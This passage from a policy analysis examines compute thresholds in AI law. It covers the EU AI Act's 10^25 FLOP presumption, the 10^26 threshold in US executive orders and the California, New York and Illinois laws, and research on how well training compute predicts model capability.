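Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example because Meta published both its size and its training data. It is a dense model, so the Commission's formula, which is the familiar 6ND, applies directly:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the threshold. Meta would have passed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, a little over a quarter of the way through training.

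The hardware method gives a somewhat higher estimate. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. Multiplying these gives between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are within 30 percent of the first estimate, and the model's legal status is the same under either method.

Meta released the model in July 2024, before these duties applied. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025. Anyone can download the model, but Meta could not use the open-source exemption, which does not cover models with systemic risk. Meta's licence also disqualifies the model because it requires very large companies to ask for separate permission, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences with restrictions that depend on the number of users.

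### The one-third rule

Many companies further train somebody else's model. The Commission did not want each of them to take on a provider's duties, so it proposed a test under which the modifier becomes a provider if its own training uses more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

The Commission made the limit relative because each extra token costs more operations on a large model than on a small one. For ordinary further training of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the test simply compares amounts of text. A third of Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens is 5.2 trillion. Suppose a company trains the model on another 5 trillion:

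6 × 405 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The modification used 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the threshold for systemic risk, but the company does not become a provider because this is only 32 percent of the original model's compute. A start-up that used the same amount of compute to train its own model would have to notify the Commission.

The rule can also leave models above the threshold unreported. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another modifies it using 2.9 × 10^24 more, or 32 percent of the original amount. The total is 1.19 × 10^25, but neither company has to report the result, because the first stayed under the threshold and the second doesn't count as a provider. This can happen whenever the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines also don't explain how to treat a model that several companies modify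 in turn, each by less than a third. But the test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide such cases differently.

A modifier that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it faces a lower limit. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that allows about 1.4 trillion tokens of further training instead of 5.2 trillion. If the original model does not have systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^23. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 33 times lower than the limit based on its actual compute. Developers who publish their compute figures give their customers much more room to adapt the model.

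A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model had systemic risk. When the Commission wrote the rule, it thought few modifications would be large enough to cross the limit, but it expected more to do so as companies spent more on further training.

### How many models are above the line

| Date | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Basis |
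|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| December 2023 | 2 or 3 | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and possibly Inflection-2 |
| June 2025 | More than 30, from 12 developers | Epoch AI's count of announced models |
| End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | 90 percent range in a 2025 forecast |

During 2024, developers announced about two models above the threshold each month. Epoch AI has to estimate the compute of many of them, and even its better estimates aren't precise enough to show which side of the threshold a nearby model is on. Its figures also mostly cover less of the training than the EU's definition does, so a full count under that definition could be higher.

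The forecast is from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), in which Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning extrapolated spending on AI training and the way developers divide it among models. They expected the number of new models above the threshold to grow each year. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they forecast 45 to 148 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI separately projected about 10 models above that higher threshold by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

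Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a moving threshold would cover. For a threshold that included only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. Such a rule would be closer to the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models. But a company planning a model could not be sure where the threshold would be when training finished, and regulators would need to know the size of the largest run.

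### Have developers reacted?

There is no well-documented case of a developer shrinking a training run to stay under 10^25 operations. Several strong models are below the threshold, but their developers had other reasons for using less compute. DeepSeek was short of chips. Llama 3.3, trained with about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, costs much less to run than Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and that is enough to explain its size.

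It is easier to tell that a product falls just below a limit with exported chips than with AI models. Anyone could calculate from Nvidia's published specifications that the H20 fell just short of an export limit. If AI developers were aiming for 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, their models would cluster there, but outsiders couldn't see the cluster because even Epoch AI's most confident estimates are too imprecise. The Commission might not see it either, since providers only have to notify it of models above the threshold, although it can ask for the technical documentation of the others.

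Whether Mistral Large 2 crossed the threshold depends on how many tokens it was trained on, which the French company Mistral did not publish when it released the model in July 2024. With 123 billion parameters, the model would cross the threshold at about 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than that to train Llama 3.1, which it released the same month. Epoch AI guessed, partly from Mistral Large 2's benchmark score, that its training used about twice the threshold. Mistral may have withheld the token count simply to protect its methods, as many companies do, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the law influenced it.

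The counting rules create incentives that could matter more as enforcement begins. A developer near the threshold could exclude the operations used to generate synthetic data by publishing the data, though this would also help its rivals. It could also train a large model for internal use only and sell a smaller one distilled from it. Companies were already using distillation to save money before the Commission wrote the exception, so an increase in distilled models would not by itself show that they were avoiding the threshold.

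### Enforcement and review in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission can now demand information and access to models, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

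The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a cautious start. The AI Office prefers to discuss a provider's practices with the company, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and intends to use formal powers where these are not enough. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If it stayed that size, Kumar and Manning's forecast would mean between three and eight or nine models above the threshold for each member of staff by the end of 2028. The burden would be smaller than this ratio suggests, because providers do most of the testing themselves and many of the models will be closely related. But with hundreds of models above the threshold, the staff would still have to decide which ones to examine.

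The first serious test of enforcement of the EU's AI rules concerned incidents at AI companies, not a dispute over FLOP. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the case in October, and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk, 2026). Critics had already complained about the pace and resources of enforcement, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October.

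The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that became law in July 2026, kept the 10^25 presumption. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists delays to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

The Commission has considered reviewing the threshold. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* summarised an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. That order is odd, because the Commission would use those criteria to judge a model on something other than compute.

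Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months. The scientific panel advises the AI Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model below the threshold. The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

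An update could raise or lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler pointed out that better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But better algorithms also make models above the threshold affordable for smaller companies, which is a reason to raise it if those models turn out to pose little danger. On Kumar and Manning's figures, raising the threshold to 10^26 would roughly halve the number of models covered at the end of 2028. The presumption would also no longer apply to models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though the Commission could still designate them individually.

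## The threshold of 10^26 operations in American law

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required AI developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Six weeks later, negotiators in Brussels agreed on a threshold of 10^25. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but by late 2026 legislators had used its threshold in three state laws and a bill before Congress, attaching very different duties to it.

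### Biden's executive order

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), concerned "dual-use foundation models". These were general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. A developer can't test an unfinished model for such abilities, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, three figures applied:

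- 10^26 operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second

Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who held its parameters, and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't stay under the threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

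The cluster threshold fits the model threshold well. At its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster at the threshold performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40 percent of that speed, it takes about a month. In 2023, a cluster this size needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if they used 16-bit numbers.

The order doesn't explain why it set the main threshold at 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of that, and probably no model had exceeded the threshold by October 2023. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training at this level would cost $70 million to $100 million. Officials probably chose this figure to learn about the next generation of models without burdening anyone who had built the current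 one. The duty to report planned training as well as finished models fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and developers reached it sooner. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 only later that year, so the general threshold may never have applied to a model on sale.

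### SB 1047 and the $100 million test

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test those models for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and keep the ability to shut the models down. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the bill's compute threshold mirrored the one in Biden's order. But the bill also set a cost threshold, covering a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

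The bill defined cost as the average market price of renting the computing power when training began. This is close to how DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million, and it leaves out the same expenses. The definition also prevented a company that owned its chips from claiming that training had cost almost nothing.

Supporters used the cost test to answer the criticism that the bill would hurt small companies. Their page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* argued that the vast majority of start-ups would have little or nothing new to do, because few developers could spend $100 million on a model.

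The cost test excluded models that met the compute test only if they could be trained for less than $100 million. By Clark's estimate, a model just over 10^26 operations could have cost less than that and escaped the bill. Meta's figures suggest a higher cost. At $2 an hour, the 30.84 million chip-hours it reported for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $62 million for 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $160 million for 10^26. If hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years, even that higher cost would fall below $100 million in about 17 months, making the dollar figure the stricter condition from then on.

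This would also have limited the state's power to update the law. Inside Global Tech explains that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not the dollar figure, which would have risen with inflation. In practice, the agency could therefore have raised the compute threshold but not lowered it very far. If it had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a model at that level would still have been exempt, because it would have cost only about $16 million at the price implied by Meta's figures.

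### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) asked whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on the system's actual risks. It warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his complaint that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

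Newsom was right that a threshold based on size can miss a dangerous specialist model. Biden's order had partly addressed this with a lower threshold for biological models, which SB 1047 didn't copy. But that omission could also have been a reason to add a biological threshold to the bill instead of vetoing it.

The objection about use is harder to settle. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, replied on his Substack, thezvi, that rules on use come too late. He argued that if companies may develop unsafe systems, the state cannot enforce restrictions on what people do with them. His argument is most persuasive for models that anyone can download and for harms that a single user could cause. When a bank uses a model to assess loans, a regulator can inspect the bank's conduct, and the model's training compute is of little help.

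### SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He had meanwhile asked a group of experts for a report on how to regulate the most advanced models, and SB 53 was meant to carry out the report's advice. An analysis by the California Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as light and based on transparency.

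California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

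Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Large frontier developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

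SB 53 is more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model than SB 1047 would have been. On a literal reading, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25. SB 1047 would have covered the result if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under SB 53, the company has none of a frontier developer's duties, even though the model it sells is well above the threshold. SB 53's definition also doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, which the European Commission's guidelines cover in detail.

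Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies just as well to SB 53, which has no lower figure for specialised models and no counterpart to the European Commission's power to designate models below its threshold. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may require more legislation. The two bills differ most in the burden they place on companies. For the developer of a harmless model above the threshold, SB 53's duty to publish documents is much lighter than SB 1047's duty to prove that the model is safe. Neither bill covers a dangerous model below the threshold.

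The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance if the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A compute threshold works well for companies trying to tell in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check because few leading developers publish enough information to calculate their compute.

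The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to another California Assembly analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that any change under the final law needs a vote of the legislature.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the bill's threshold combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million. The bill defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models, and it exempted universities doing academic research.

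According to JD Supra, the original act also covered a smaller model that learned from a frontier model through distillation, if the smaller model's own computing cost more than $5 million. At Clark's prices, that is about 5 to 7 × 10^24 operations. The rule would have closed a gap that remains open in Europe.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's law. New York adopted California's test for which models to cover, which has no cost condition and no rule for distilled models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the amendment replaced the spending test for large developers with California's threshold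 of $500 million in revenue. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to Davis Polk.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which is modelled on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Unlike those laws, SB 315 requires large developers to hire outside auditors.

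The table compares the main American texts. The last is a bill that members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026.

| Text | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Added tests | Main duties | Who may update the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Training | Tens of billions of parameters | Report plans, security and test results to the government | Commerce Department |
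| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning | Original training and fine-tuning, separately | Compute cost over $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | Test for catastrophic risks, be able to shut down, report incidents | State agency, from 2027 |
| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Training and later changes, together | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish safety plans and model reports, report incidents in 15 days | Legislature, with yearly advice |
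| RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | 10^26 | Follows California | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California, but report incidents in 72 hours and register ownership | Legislature; officials can write detailed rules |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | 10^26 | Training and later changes, together | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | Similar to California, plus yearly audits and, for the largest companies, licensed verifiers | Commerce official, upwards only |

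South Korea has also adopted the figure. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold. A government decree sets that threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the science ministry add further criteria. South Korea could have taken the number from US federal policy or California law, or chosen it separately as a round figure near the largest training runs of 2025.

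The borrowing is easier to trace in the United States, because the state laws repeat the order's unusual phrase "integer or floating-point operations". A shared threshold means that a company operating in several states needs to calculate only one total, and California's law, SB 53, directs the Department of Technology to follow a federal definition where it can. SB 53's findings explain why the law concentrates on the most advanced models, but not why those begin at 10^26. The same threshold that probably covered no models in 2023 will, on Kumar and Manning's forecast, cover dozens, and perhaps more than a hundred, by the end of 2028.

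### What the revenue test changes

The rules apply a compute test to models, then a revenue test to the companies that train them. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations has to publish the basic report California requires, but not a safety plan. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under these rules.

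Dougherty wrote that the Illinois law applied to models that "generate more than $500 million in annual revenue", but the $500 million is the developer's revenue from all its products, so a model that earns nothing can be covered.

The California legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff. Accountants also already calculate it. But revenue has no direct connection with danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and no products could train one of the world's most capable models and remain in the lower tier. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if a company first exceeds $500 million in 2026, the heavier duties don't begin until 2027.

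New York's original test measured spending on computing, so it would have covered a laboratory with nothing to sell. The FRONTIER Act partly returns to that approach. As published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue. For a very large developer, the figures are $10 billion and $5 billion. Unlike SB 1047's measure of cost, this spending includes security and evaluation, so more safety testing would move a company closer to the higher tier. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties however much it spent.

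### Federal law at the end of 2026

Since Biden's order ended, the federal government has moved towards testing what models can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models. Under the text published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the director bases this decision on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and defend against them.

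Newsom had asked for a test of actual risk, and for cyberattacks this classified standard comes much closer to that than the 10^26 threshold does. But a developer can calculate its compute before training begins, while it has to ask the government whether a model meets the classified standard. Outsiders can't check the answer or argue that officials set the standard in the wrong place. That matters less while participation is voluntary, but if the government made it compulsory, companies would have good reason to demand a public rule.

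Federal rules still use compute figures. The Treasury's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, which took effect in January 2025, prohibit investments in companies developing systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological. They also require investors to notify the Treasury about some systems above 10^23. That same month the Commerce Department published export controls on the parameters of unreleased models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but said in May that it would not enforce them. An earlier Senate bill reused the order's 10^20 operations per second to define the data centres it covered.

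The FRONTIER Act would put the threshold of 10^26 operations into a federal statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware, and could raise it but not lower it.

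That restriction could conflict with the bill's instructions to the under secretary, who is supposed to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. If better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's largest, those instructions would require a lower threshold, but the under secretary could not set one.

The consequences would be greater than under the state laws because the bill also contains emergency powers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not count a model below 10^26 operations as a frontier model, so the secretary could not use this power against it even if tests had revealed such a risk.

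The bill would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk duties on developers, a provision aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to the summary. Congress has been arguing over such pre-emption for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, which would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years.

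The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Its December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, told federal agencies to consider withholding some grants from states whose AI laws conflict with the administration's policy. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to look at a national disclosure standard.

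By September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees. That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a separate bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state laws. The dispute was continuing at the end of November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since the previous December. Congress had not passed a law overriding the states. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's first recommendations on whether to keep the 10^26 threshold are due by the same day.

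## How well training compute identifies the models that matter

The European and American thresholds are useful only if training compute can identify which models need a regulator's attention. Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a first filter. Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

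### The case for a first filter

Regulators can't examine every AI model, so they need a simple way to choose which ones to examine. Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure available for this because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it easily, and using less of it generally makes a model worse. Training also costs more as compute increases, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford lawyers and testers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100.

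Before a training run starts, developers also know roughly how much compute it will take, so they can protect the model from theft during training.

Outsiders can also check the training compute figure. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or design. Checking is harder if a customer uses several providers. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a rule in SB 1047 that would have made data centres identify any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model. A customer who divided the work could stay below that amount at each data centre. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from autumn 2024, argues that secret training is very unlikely because a company would have to spend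 hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government. This argument applies better to large American companies than to developers beyond the law's reach.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" and don't claim that it measures danger, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. If each link were linear with a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.5. Compute would then explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

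They therefore want a threshold to trigger only notification, testing and a risk assessment, plus a few precautions that the developer can drop if the tests show they are unnecessary. The law should base any further safeguards on the test results rather than the compute figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that a compute threshold should never determine when a risky activity may go ahead. European law already uses user counts this way for websites. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, but the user count doesn't determine what it must do about them.

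### Hooker's objections

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Its main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In two years, the average of the best daily scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

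These comparisons exaggerate her point because they use parameters, while the laws measure compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24. Llama 3 8B, the better model, still used less compute, but the gap was about fivefold, compared with about 22-fold in parameters.

Her other objections don't depend on the leaderboard. Two models trained with the same amount of compute get the same rating, even if only one was trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each one without becoming more dangerous. Scaling laws predict pretraining loss but not when a particular ability will appear, so nobody can calculate how much compute makes a model able to help with a biological weapon. Hooker also pointed out that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or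 10^26.

Her employer, Cohere, published a shorter version for policymakers. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers might game the thresholds instead of reducing risk. Cohere had no obvious commercial interest in this argument, since most of the burden of the thresholds would have fallen on its larger rivals.

The two sides agree on several points. Hooker accepts that a count of operations is the same on any hardware and that cloud companies could help check it. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. Both papers cite research suggesting that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. All three researchers want governments to update their thresholds and use other measures as well.

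Hooker argues that compute alone is not good enough as a first filter and wants an index that combines it with test results. Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter has to work cheaply and before anyone has test results. Who is right depends partly on how well compute indicates capability, which researchers have since measured.

### Scores at equal compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. They then related this estimate to the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, controlling for release period and developer.

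Training compute explained 32 percent of the variation in scores, and 45 percent among models from ten major developers. Differences between developers explained another 14 percent in the full group. Almost half of the variation came from differences between individual models that the analysis couldn't attribute to compute, date or developer.

On average, ten times the training compute would raise a score from 50 percent to 69 percent. But efficiency varies widely among major developers' models. After allowing for company and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. With equal compute, two such models might score 35 and 65 percent.

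Compute mattered much more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. They estimate that compute accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. They also estimate that GPT-4.5 was trained with 10^27.6 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a far larger factor than any advantage in method.

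That estimate is probably much too high. It came from the website LifeArchitect.ai and is about 40 times the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution to the improvement between the two models falls from 2.9 to 2.1 on the study's scale, where the whole improvement is 2.5, but compute is still the largest contributor. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates and found the same general pattern.

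Training compute can therefore reliably distinguish between models whose compute differs by a factor of thousands, but it is a poor way to rank models when the difference is a factor of ten or twenty. An efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP could match an inefficient one from the same company trained with 10^25. This is a serious weakness for a legal threshold, because a regulator's hardest decisions concern models near the threshold.

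The study also left out reasoning models, because it had no data on the compute they use to generate their reasoning. When the ten excluded models were added to the analysis, progress at the top depended less on training compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models, including reasoning models. It used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, but there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at its release, scored 2.09, slightly below the 2.16 scored by o1-mini, a much smaller reasoning model.

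Even a strong correlation between compute and capability can overstate the effect of compute. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that general capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date. Newer models usually have more compute and better methods, so in a simple comparison, some of the gains from better methods look like gains from compute. The evidence is also thinnest for the models legislators care about most, because developers of closed models publish little about their training.

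### How fast the required compute falls

If better methods multiply algorithmic efficiency by g every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls as follows:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, three years later, which is slightly more than GPT-3 took. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that had just reached the European threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, using less than 4 percent of the threshold compute.

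Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three similar estimates. Amodei puts the gain at fourfold a year, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, and Gundlach and colleagues inferred a threefold yearly gain from the falling prices of open models.

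Mertens and colleagues found that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between their first and last periods, or about 3.5-fold a year. But nearly all of that gain came between the first and second periods. Their estimates for the second and third periods are almost equal, so even the direction of the trend after mid-2024 is unclear.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 1 to 50. To separate better methods from extra compute, they needed families of models trained in the same way at different sizes, and they had enough data for only three, all from Meta. Two implied gains of four- and fivefold a year, and Llama 3.1 implied twentyfold. They didn't know why Llama 3.1 differed.

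The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any developer has used to reach each level on an index of test scores. Its weighted average is sixtyfold a year, while the median across levels is sixteenfold. The author expects about twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200.

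| Yearly gain (g) | Estimate | What 10^25 FLOP becomes after three years |
|---:|---|---:|
| 2.8 | Epoch AI, from the eight-month halving time | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 3 | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 3.5 | Mertens and colleagues | 2.3 × 10^23 |
| 4 | Amodei | 1.6 × 10^23 |
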